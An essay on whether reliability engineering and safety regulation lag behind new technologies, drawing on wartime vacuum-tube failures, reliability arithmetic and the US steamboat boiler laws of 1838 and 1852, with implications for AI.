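# Do reliability and regulation lag behind new technology? The historical record and what it suggests for AI

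## The two claims and what would test them

Dangerous new technologies eventually attract engineers who specialise in preventing failures and officials who write rules. Two claims about the timing are common. The first, reliability lag, is that a technology's power or number of users grows faster than engineers can reduce its failures. The second, regulatory lag, is that governments adopt binding rules only after the technology has done serious harm. Both claims are vaguer than they look. They predate artificial intelligence (AI) but now recur in arguments about it. If they are true, standards for reliable AI systems will probably arrive after the first major incidents.

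### Who makes the claims

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, describes reliability lag as a historical pattern in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She writes that inventions have often "gotten ahead of their scientific underpinnings and engineering knowledge", and that more accidents happened until the knowledge caught up. Her example is the high-pressure steam engine. She thinks the problem has grown worse because a basic discovery once took about 30 years to become a product and now takes two or three, which leaves less time for testing. She cites no source for those figures.

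Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar claim about AI agents, which are programs that take actions to complete tasks, such as editing code or managing a database. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also cite a survey of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. The survey shows that many people find AI unreliable, but that could be true even if reliability were improving quickly.

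More has been written about regulatory lag. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the version they describe, a dramatic event stirs public opinion and elected officials respond to the outcry. Scholars contrast this account with capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The events that Carpenter and Sin list include the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide, but also publications, such as Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the Nader Report on car safety. Where a law followed a book, it came just after publicity about harm, and the harm itself may have gone on for years.

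The idea is also common outside universities. *The Catastrophes Behind Today's Safety Regulations* (2024), from the Australian radio station 7HOFM, describes "Every regulation is written in blood" as a common saying in aviation, the military and workplace safety. In *The Blood Rule*, a former flight safety officer in the US Military Airlift Command recalls complaining that obvious safety rules were nearly impossible to get enacted. A superior replied, in cruder words, that nothing would change until there were bodies on the hillside.

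Some writers who seem to be making this claim are making a different one, about speed. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, so that some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. But a law can be slow in this sense and still arrive before anyone is hurt, if the harm takes even longer to appear. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports a similar concern from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that governments are struggling to keep pace with AI.

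Russell has also passed on a remark directly about harm, which has been printed in two versions. In the version that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the head of an AI company does not expect governments to step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In the version from NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, such a disaster "would get governments to regulate". An unnamed executive's opinion at second hand is weak evidence about governments, but the difference in wording changes what would refute the claim. The first version makes a disaster necessary for regulation, so a single rule that came before any harm would be a counterexample. The second makes a disaster sufficient, and would be refuted by a disaster that led to no regulation. Regulatory lag is a claim of necessity, because it includes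 the words "only after".

### Capability, reliability and harm

Capability is what a system can do at its best: its speed, its power, the hardest task it completes. Reliability is how consistently it does what it should, under stated conditions and for a stated time. This definition closely follows the entry on *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The conditions include stress, environment and maintenance, and operating cycles or distance can replace time. A separate Electropedia entry defines *reliability* as a measure, the probability that an item performs as required over a given interval. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in time t is e^(−λt).

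Reliability engineering is the discipline that measures, predicts and reduces failures. Failures include more than broken parts. Leveson points to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component met its specification and the fault lay in how the components worked together. A very capable system can be erratic, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits.

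Two more terms connect reliability to injuries. Exposure is the amount of use, in miles, patients, hours or requests. The failure rate is the number of failures or deaths per unit of exposure, such as deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Together with severity, the average harm that each failure does, they give an identity:

harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Road safety researchers have used this breakdown for decades. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of injured people as exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × injured people per accident. The equation is always true because the denominators cancel. It helps show which of the three quantities has changed, and Connected Automated Driving's guidance on *Traffic safety* (2025) applies the same three to automated vehicles.

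An invented case shows why the separation matters. Suppose a new type of delivery robot runs for 1 million hours in its first year and has 20 accidents, one in ten of which kills somebody, so two people die. Ten years later the accident rate has fallen tenfold, to 2 per million hours, but use has grown fortyfold, to 40 million hours, so there are 80 accidents and 8 deaths. The robot is ten times safer per hour but kills four times as many people a year. Each year, on average, use grew by about 45 per cent, the accident rate fell by about 21 per cent, and deaths rose by about 15 per cent. To hold deaths at two a year, engineers would have had to cut the accident rate fortyfold, or cut it tenfold and also reduce the share of accidents that kill from one in ten to one in forty.

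So "reliability lags" can mean three things:

- The failure rate rises, so that each hour of use becomes more dangerous.
- The failure rate falls more slowly than use grows, so that total harm increases.
- The failure rate falls more slowly than capability rises.

The robot is only a case of growing total harm, unless its capability also rose more than tenfold. Leveson's statement mixes two of these cases. She says that risk increased until engineering caught up, which describes a rising failure rate, and that technology changes faster than engineering techniques, which compares two speeds of improvement. Rabanser and colleagues compare reliability with capability.

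That comparison is the hardest to test, because capability and failure have no common unit, so there is no natural way to say whether doubling speed is more or less progress than halving crashes. Rabanser and colleagues put accuracy and reliability on scales from 0 to 1 and compare the gains, but the result depends partly on how they built the scales. The choice of exposure unit can also hide or create an improvement. If a vehicle doubles its speed and crashes just as often per hour, its crashes per mile fall by half. For a related reason, Nilsson separates accidents per vehicle kilometre from accidents per person kilometre, since a full bus and a car with one occupant can travel the same distance but carry very different numbers of people.

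The three factors also affect one another. Nilsson notes that speed changes both the chance of an accident and its consequences, and that a change in traffic can alter the accident risk. Average severity can also conceal a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety from the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which is the identity without the exposure term. They leave that score out of their overall average because, they argue, a system that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would look acceptable on it.

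### What counts as a rule, and as following harm

A standard is a written technical requirement, which may be voluntary, contractual or binding in law. Trade lawyers use the word more narrowly. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, uses it for requirements "with which compliance is voluntary" and calls compulsory ones technical regulations. Several instruments can make a requirement enforceable, and they tend to appear at different times.

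Firms are free to ignore a voluntary standard, though customers and insurers may come to expect it. Anyone who wants a contract must meet the buyer's purchasing requirements, so a large buyer such as an army can impose them without legislation. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* deals with purchasing specifications separately from standards and technical regulations. Liability makes a firm pay for harm after the event. A licence is a permission that a firm or person must hold before selling or operating something. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It may create licences, make a voluntary standard compulsory or leave the details to an agency. For regulatory lag, licences, agency regulations and statutes count as binding rules because each sets a duty in advance.

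General liability law usually exists before a new technology does, so the technology is seldom free of legal constraint before a statute is passed. This complicates the claim that regulation lags. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and the cost of administration. By this reasoning, a late statute can be sensible, because regulators may know much less about a new machine than its makers do. The argument weakens as the possible harm grows, since a firm cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

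"Regulation follows harm" can be read in more than one way, as "reliability lags" can. Suppose that the delivery robot first kills somebody in year one, a statute comes in year ten, and the worst accident happens in year fifteen. Both critics and defenders of regulators could cite the statute, because it came after the first death but before the worst accident. Or suppose that legislators had extended a law about road vehicles to cover the robot before its launch. They would have been reacting to deaths from an older technology, but for the robot the rule would be anticipatory, meaning that it was adopted before the harm it addresses occurred.

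### Two traps in the evidence

People remember cases because something went wrong. 7HOFM's article goes through ten disasters that led to reform, and Mental Floss' *The Gruesome Origins of 7 Safety Laws* does the same for seven laws. Every entry supports regulatory lag, and no entry could have done otherwise, because the writers looked only for disasters with a law attached. A fair test needs all four of these combinations:

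| | Binding rule adopted | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm came first | The familiar stories | Disasters that changed nothing |
| No serious harm came first | Anticipatory rules | Technologies that stayed harmless, or have been lucky so far |

If harm is necessary for regulation, the anticipatory cell should be empty. If harm is sufficient, every disaster should lead to regulation, but this second prediction fails. Political scientists use John Kingdon's 1984 term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that draws public and political attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that many disasters never produce the mobilisation that focusing-event theory associates with them. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw attention but do not often change policy. Examples for the anticipatory cell are harder to find,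 because a rule that works in advance prevents the disaster that people would have written about.

The same bias affects beliefs about reliability. The news covers crashes but not uneventful journeys, so calculating a failure rate requires a count of total use as well as accidents.

The other trap is that a law passed after a disaster may have been drafted before it. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children in the United States, and in June 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* describes the US regulator's role in new medicines as "born out of tragedy". The deaths may have rescued or reshaped the bill, but the push for it began earlier. Carpenter and Sin list Senate hearings on earlier versions in 1933, 1934 and 1935, and *Food and drug legislation in the New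 Deal*, a history of the Act, covers a five-year struggle. The regulator's own account, the FDA's *Part II*, traces the push for a new law to Roosevelt's election.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 played a similar role in the passage of the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill broke a long legislative deadlock. To credit a disaster with a law, then, a historian has to know what proposals already existed, and whether the disaster changed the law's content or only when it passed.

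### Five dates for each case

Cars, medical devices and early internet services differ so much that only a few facts about each are comparable. Five dates do most of the work:

- the first serious harm, meaning a death or a comparable injury or loss;
- the first systematic reliability method, when engineers in the field began to count, predict or test for failures in a repeatable way;
- the first shared standard, which more than one organisation used;
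- the first binding rule;
- the first measured effect of that rule, when somebody had data to show whether failures fell.

Regulatory lag, at its simplest, is the time between the first harm and the first binding rule. The date of the first method shows whether engineers started work before the law required it. A shared standard that predates the first serious harm would be the closest precedent for what people hope to do with AI. The date the failure rate fell matters because a rule can exist for years without changing the rate, and because the rate may have been falling anyway.

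These dates show the order of events but cannot establish causes. The date of the first harm also depends partly on chance. Nilsson treats accidents as rare random events that follow a Poisson distribution, so if m accidents are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). If each fatal accident kills one person, the delivery robot, with two deaths expected in its first year, has about a one-in-seven chance of killing nobody that year. With a tenth as much use, that chance would be about four in five, though the robot would be just as dangerous per hour. An early record without deaths may therefore mean only that few people are using the machine yet, and a rule that comes a year before or after the first death is weak evidence about whether regulation lags.

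## Why engineers expect reliability to come late

Engineers began to specialise in counting failures in the 1940s and 1950s, mainly because of unreliable vacuum tubes, the sealed glass components that amplified and switched signals before the transistor. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the idea of measuring reliability to the years after the First World War, when engineers compared the accidents per hour of flight of aircraft with one, two and four engines. According to *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (2006), statistics and mass production made a separate discipline possible, and unreliable tubes sped up its creation.

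### Tubes that kept failing

Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer (1956), in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment*, collected the wartime figures for the US Air Force. Up to 60 per cent of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged, and as much as half of the equipment and spares in storage became useless before anyone used them. The electronics on bombers ran for barely 20 hours without trouble. The Navy kept nine tubes in its supply line for every tube in use, and in 1949 about 70 per cent of its electronic equipment was still not working properly. A Defense Department survey found radio sets in trouble 14 per cent of the time, sonar 48 per cent and radar 84 per cent, though "in trouble" could mean anything from a dead set to a badly tuned one. But Carhart (1952), in the RAND Corporation paper *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, similarly estimates that only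 about a third of the electronic gear on the Navy's ships was working properly.

In the oral history *C. Raymond Knight*, Knight (1999) recalls that tubes were failing because equipment designers ran them outside their rated voltages and fitted them with shields that trapped the heat. The military had blamed shock and vibration and bought strengthened tubes, but vibration was a small part of the problem. The evidence came from the airlines, which were still flying with military electronics. Knight, then a tube engineer at General Electric, began working with them in 1948 through Aeronautical Radio Inc. (ARINC), a company they owned. The airlines returned failed tubes and recorded how many hours each had run.

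In 1951 the armed services hired ARINC to do the same for them. Its staff collected 45,013 tubes from eight bases, which had 489,049 tube sockets between them. Military equipment held a mixture of old and new tubes, so the staff refitted whole sets with marked tubes to know each one's running time. By August 1954 Cornell University had examined about 100,000 tubes from ARINC and manufacturers. Roughly 30 per cent of those it tested met the military specification, although maintenance crews had thrown them out. Some units replaced every tube after a fixed number of hours.

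In December 1950 the Defense Department formed a temporary group to study the whole problem. The group recommended numerical reliability requirements, laboratory and field tests of new equipment before full production, and a permanent committee. The department created that committee, the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), on 21 August 1952. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* gives AGREE's 1957 report a founding role because it helped to turn the scattered work of the 1950s into one discipline. Manufacturers began to run "reliability demonstration" tests, in which they had to show that sample equipment met a required figure. The electronics company RCA (1969) said it had run the first one under AGREE.

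Systematic counting therefore began several years after the armed forces had come to depend on the equipment, and shared requirements came several years after that. Engineers have since given general reasons to expect such a delay, and three of these reasons have a simple mathematical form.

### More parts, more ways to fail

A US destroyer carried 60 vacuum tubes in 1937 and 3,200 in 1952. If tubes had kept failing at the same hourly rate, a crew in 1952 would have dealt with 53 times as many failures as a crew in 1937. To keep the number of failures level, manufacturers would have had to cut the failure rate per tube by about 23 per cent every year for 15 years.

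The effect on a whole system follows from the product rule. Suppose that a system works only if all its n parts work, which engineers call a series system, and that the parts fail independently. The chance that the system works is the product of the parts' reliabilities:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a system needs all n of its parts to work, and the parts fail independently with the same reliability r, the system's reliability is rⁿ. With parts that are each 99.9 per cent reliable, a system of 400 parts works 67 per cent of the time, and a system of 1,000 parts works 37 per cent of the time. Høyland and Rausand credit the rule to Robert Lusser, who analysed Germany's V-1 missile after its first ten launches had all failed. Carhart applied it to American missiles and found that a missile with 300 parts in series, each 99 per cent reliable, would work one time in twenty.

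Carhart also calculated how reliable each part must be for the whole system to meet a given target. The services generally accepted that about 5 per cent of piloted aircraft would abort their missions. For a missile of 50 parts to do as well, each part could fail only about once in a thousand flights. As a rule of thumb, if a system has n parts, each part's failure probability has to be about 1/n of the system's.

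So added capability can lower reliability. If designers double a 400-part system to 800 parts to give it a new function, its reliability falls from 67 to 45 per cent. To recover the loss they need either parts that are 99.95 per cent reliable or redundancy, which means spare parts that take over when others fail. In Carhart's example, one guidance system works 75 per cent of the time. With two in parallel, the missile loses guidance only if both fail, which has a probability of ¼ × ¼, so guidance works 94 per cent of the time. Reaching that figure requires a reliable switch between the two systems and independent failures. Redundancy also adds weight, which missile designers could rarely accept.

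Henney and colleagues thought their contemporaries drew the wrong lesson from this arithmetic, and described people who demanded simpler equipment as "whistling in the dark". An amplifier with four stages can be more reliable than one with three, because the extra stage lets the designer run every tube more gently and correct for drift. The large computers of the 1950s were very complex but highly reliable, partly because some of the added circuits checked for errors or duplicated calculations. The product rule holds for parts whose failure stops the system, and some added parts can fail without stopping it.

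### Learning from failures

The German V-2 rocket became more reliable while remaining complex. By Carhart's account, two of the first 18 launches succeeded. Over three years of development, testing and training, the Germans fired some 3,000 rockets and made about 62,000 changes to a design of about 30,000 parts. In combat in 1944 and 1945, 75 to 80 per cent of the rockets worked.

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described a regular pattern in this kind of improvement. When engineers test equipment and fix the faults they find, the average time between failures tends to rise as a power of total test time:

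M = K × T^α

Here T is the total test time so far, M is T divided by the number of failures so far, K sets the starting level, and α measures how fast the engineers are learning. α is often between about 0.3 and 0.5. Because M still includes the early failures, it understates the current average time between failures, which is M/(1 − α).

Suppose that a new radar set fails five times in its first 100 hours, and that α is 0.4:

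| Total test hours | Failures so far | Average hours between failures | Current hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 126 | 210 |
| 100,000 | 315 | 317 | 528 |

Each tenfold increase in testing multiplies the time between failures by only 2.5. To make that time ten times longer, engineers need about 316 times as much testing.

Software can follow a similar curve. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew 11.7-fold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.65-fold, or roughly as test time to the power 0.53. This is one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same diminishing returns consistently. They suggest that testers meet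 the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and each repair brings less benefit. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

The same curve gives a reason to expect yearly failures to grow while a technology spreads. If engineers learn as much from an hour of ordinary use as from an hour of testing, cumulative failures grow as T^(1−α). With α at 0.4 and use growing by 45 per cent a year, the failure rate falls by about 14 per cent a year, but yearly failures rise by about 25 per cent a year. They start to fall only when growth in use slows enough. The invented delivery robot followed this pattern.

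Duane's curve is an observed regularity, and reliability stops improving if nobody finds out why things fail. When the US Army tested captured V-2s after the war, 36 of 68 launches failed, and investigators established the cause in six cases. Repairs can also introduce new faults, which most models of reliability growth ignore, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Henney and colleagues add that equipment may be produced before the lessons from earlier failures are applied. The drawings for a single portion of one widely used piece of military equipment had needed about 30,000 changes since the prototype, so maintenance crews never caught up.

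The equation does not require the test hours to come from customers. A manufacturer could run the radar set for 100,000 hours before selling any. Whether that would be worth the cost depends partly on how much testing can prove.

### Proof before use

A clean test record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). A thousand clean trials support only the claim that the system fails fewer than about three times per thousand.

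The requirement becomes very large when the acceptable rate is low. The recent US rate for all road traffic is close to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a new kind of car is safer than that, a company would have to drive it about 273 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred test cars 27 years at 100,000 miles a year each. If one death occurred, the target would rise to about 430 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average would have a one-in-twenty chance of covering the original 273 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would still fail to do so about a quarter of the time.

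*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made the argument about computers that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. The target for these systems can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, usually the most that a budget allowed, the wait would be about 114,000 years.

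Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first was to fit a growth curve to the bugs already found and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. The second was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they do not, it could be as high as about one in 100.

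Independence is doubtful because programmers can make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli point out that even an experiment with no shared failures would not prove independence. A shared fault that causes a failure once in ten million hours would probably stay hidden through a century of testing.

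They allow one exception, for systems that handle inputs rarely but can be tested on them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the waiting time falls to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't help with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It may help with other systems if the test inputs resemble real ones and somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones.

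Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion, but note that a system may be reliable enough before anyone can show that it is. Good engineering practice, earlier products and mathematical analysis all add some confidence, but in their view not enough to validate complex software at these levels. They do not regard the targets as absurd, since one failure per billion hours still implies about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 airliners over 30 years. More than three decades later, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, finds that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

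The strongest statistical evidence about very rare failures comes from large-scale use, when the public is already exposed to the risk. Frequent failures can be measured without large-scale use. For example, a tester can show in a few months that a tube lasts 500 hours.

### Who pays for failures

Engineers also blame the market. A demonstration can show a buyer a product's speed or range, but not its failure rate. Knight surveyed industrial users of tubes in the late 1940s and found that all wanted more reliability but none would pay for it.

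Henney and colleagues describe how military purchasing made this worse. A manufacturer might build a set for long enough to learn that its capacitors fail after a few hundred hours. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm bases its bid on better, more expensive capacitors and loses to a newcomer that doesn't know about the problem and bids less. The buyer cannot punish the winner later, because the production run is over by the time the failures appear. Specifications at the time covered performance, cost, size and weight, but usually not reliability.

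When a product fails, the harm often falls on people other than its maker. *An engineering progress report on reliable tubes* (Moe, 1953) observes that makers of home radios expected tubes to fail and owners to replace them. According to Reliabilityweb's *Introduction to Reliability Engineering*, once a warranty runs out, only the customer suffers from a failure, apart from any damage to the maker's reputation. A bystander injured by a machine had no say in buying it. Liability law makes the maker pay for only some of this harm, for the reasons Shavell gives.

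Carhart thought it sometimes made sense to put capability first. Until a missile has shown that it can do its job, he wrote, reliability is "secondary in importance". Engineers who perfect the valves of a rocket that cannot reach its target have wasted their time. On this view, some of the lag is sensible, and the trouble starts when a rocket goes into service before engineers have made it reliable.

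Reliability can come sooner where the buyer pays for failures. Airlines paid for their own maintenance, and in 1948 they agreed to pay more for better tubes, three years before the military began its own programme. Henney and colleagues cite one special tube that saved more than $240,000 a year in servicing one type of airliner radio. Factory owners were equally strict, since a breakdown that stopped a production line could put them off electronics for years. A warranty moves the cost of early failures to the maker. An insurer that expects to pay claims can charge more for a badly designed machine or refuse to cover it. Large buyers can write reliability into contracts, and firms that run their own services can set limits for themselves. Some internet companies later did this with error budgets, which cap how much failure they will tolerate before they hold back new features.

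Buying power does little to improve reliability when the buyer cares more about getting the equipment. The largest buyer, the US military, has had mixed results. In 1951 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to make reliability "a prime objective" at every stage of buying and using electronic equipment. Yet *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) says that half of the 52 major defence systems reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011 fell short on reliability. It explains that urgently needed systems often go into the field before anyone has shown that they are reliable enough.

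Warranties and reputation probably work best on failures that are common enough to notice, so they should reduce everyday breakdowns early and do much less to prevent rare disasters. An airline that replaces tubes every week knows which supplier is better. But no customer can tell from experience whether a control system will fail catastrophically once in ten million hours or once in a billion, and by the rule of three, the supplier may not know either.

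Theory alone cannot show how long the lag lasts, or whether it lasts at all. The product rule gives a system's reliability from that of its parts, but not how fast the parts will improve. In electronics they improved greatly. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, contrasts the 20 trouble-free hours of wartime bomber electronics with an average of more than 950 in later equipment. Duane's α comes from test data and can differ from one product to the next. The economic argument depends on who pays in each industry. None of the equations can show whether a law was needed to reduce failures.

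## Steamboat boilers before and after the first US safety laws

Steamboats on the western rivers of the United States (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) are the oldest case in which failure rates can test both claims. Fatal boiler accidents began there in 1816. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852. Economists have estimated how far people travelled on the boats in each year from 1825 to 1860.

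### From the first explosion to the law of 1852

The historian John G. Burke gave the standard account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). He argued that owners left to themselves failed to keep passengers safe, and that a public outcry backed by technical experts gradually weakened the American belief that business should police itself. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, gives a similar account and credits the laws with a sharp fall in explosions and deaths.

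According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly explosion came on 9 June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded nearly all of the crew. In 1817 a panel set up by Philadelphia's city council recommended that every boat have two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and that boilers be proof-tested like gun barrels. The city forwarded the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but these state laws did not cover boats that travelled between states, as most did.

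In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of craftsmen and scientists, to find out why boilers burst. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the popular explanations. Many engineers believed that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. Bache's team found that adding water lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. They also disproved the theory that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. In a quarry outside Philadelphia they burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, which showed that an explosion did not need a sudden surge. A second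 group measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

Bache's report came with a draft law. According to Mashaw (2008), a scholar of administrative law, the draft specified which metals builders could use and how thick the plates had to be, and it required a hydrostatic test at three times the working pressure. In a hydrostatic test, inspectors fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure above the working level. A weak boiler leaks or splits without exploding, because compressed water stores far less energy than steam.

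The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House did not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and the bill became law by July. The explosion seems to have influenced the law's timing more than its content, since Congress left out almost all of the Institute's technical advice.

The U.S. Congress's *An act to provide for the better security of the lives* required federal judges to appoint boiler inspectors when owners asked for them, and owners paid five dollars per inspection. Inspectors had to state whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the law gave them no criteria for deciding. The law relied mainly on punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts had to treat a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

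In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, reported that the law was not working. Owners could choose the most lenient inspector along their route. Prosecutors had brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the convicted men later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. The law also required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which could cause an explosion in some conditions. Burke hoped that insurers would demand safer boats, but they had stopped covering boiler explosions by 1842. In 1843 Congress was still asking examiners whether hydrostatic pressure was the best way to test a boiler.

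The law of August 1852 created a permanent, salaried inspection service. Inspectors tested each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and two safety valves, one of them locked, as the Philadelphia panel had recommended 35 years earlier. According to a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, crews had previously hung extra weights on the valves to keep other boats from beating them. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. Mashaw thinks these powers, more than the technical rules, made the 1852 law better than the 1838 law.

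### Explosions per mile

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, questioned whether the unregulated system had been failing. They combined a corrected list of explosions with estimates of person-miles, the total distance travelled by passengers and crew. Multiplying their rates by their person-miles gives the number of explosions and deaths:

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths |
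|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 0.0795 | 30 |
| 1832 | 231 | 2 | 0.0087 | 4 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 0.0236 | 282 |
| 1839 | 706 | 7 | 0.0099 | 74 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 0.0079 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 0.0022 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 0.0022 | 111 |

Between 1825 and 1852 the explosion rate fell tenfold while travel grew fortyfold, so the number of explosions quadrupled. The invented delivery robot example has the same proportions. Deaths rose eightfold, because the average explosion killed about 15 people in 1852, up from between seven and eight in 1825, when the boats were smaller and less crowded. Langlois and colleagues note that steamboat explosions killed people at roughly the rate that cars did for much of the twentieth century. According to Paskoff, in *Troubled Waters*, most steamboat disasters were caused by river hazards such as sunken trees, rocks and sandbars.

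To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of the explosion rate. It included the year, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people on a boat, and a variable that equals 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049, and since e^(−1.049) is 0.35, the law of 1852 was associated with about 65 per cent fewer explosions per mile than the trend alone would have produced. The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from about a third to about four fifths. The effect was not significant when they moved the break between the two periods to 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker when they moved it to 1854 or 1856.

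They also used the pattern from before the law to project what would have happened without it. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095, against the actual 0.0022. The projection implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, and 47 occurred. The projection for 1853 may be too high, since it is above the actual rate in 1849, 1851 and 1852. But even if the average rate of 1849 to 1852 had continued, about 17 boats would have exploded in 1853, and the chance of five or fewer would have been below one in a thousand. The gap then narrowed, because the projected rate kept falling and the actual rate did not. By 1860 the projected rate was 0.0037. At that pace it would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864, so the law may have brought about the improvement roughly a decade before it would have happened anyway.

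People at the time also noticed the fall in deaths, but they exaggerated it. In August 1853 a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, signed "An Engineer", reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. In 1857 the inspectors compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law with 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the 1,571 figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. The economists' figures imply that explosions killed 899 people from 1848 to 1852 and 232 from 1853 to 1857, still a fall of about three quarters.

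The result for the 1838 law is harder to accept. Langlois and colleagues report that a variable for the law was "never significant", but they do not print the equation that includes it. But the average yearly rate fell from about 0.0195 in 1831–1838 to 0.0093 in 1839–1852, and the whole drop came in 1839, the law's first full year. A downward trend line can account for much of a one-time drop like this, especially when the rates of the 1820s are high and erratic. The failings that Edmund Burke described make a large effect unlikely, but the regression does not rule out a modest one.

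### What made boilers safer before 1852

Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, and a 1994 article with the same title) uses steam engines to explain accidents involving computers. Engineers quickly learned how steam acted in an engine's cylinder but knew little about what happened inside the boiler, and higher pressures strained boilers beyond what their designs could bear. She sees a similar gap in computing, where methods for writing safe software have lagged behind hardware. She also holds that effective measures rapidly reduced accident rates only after scientists understood how boilers generate steam, well after 1850.

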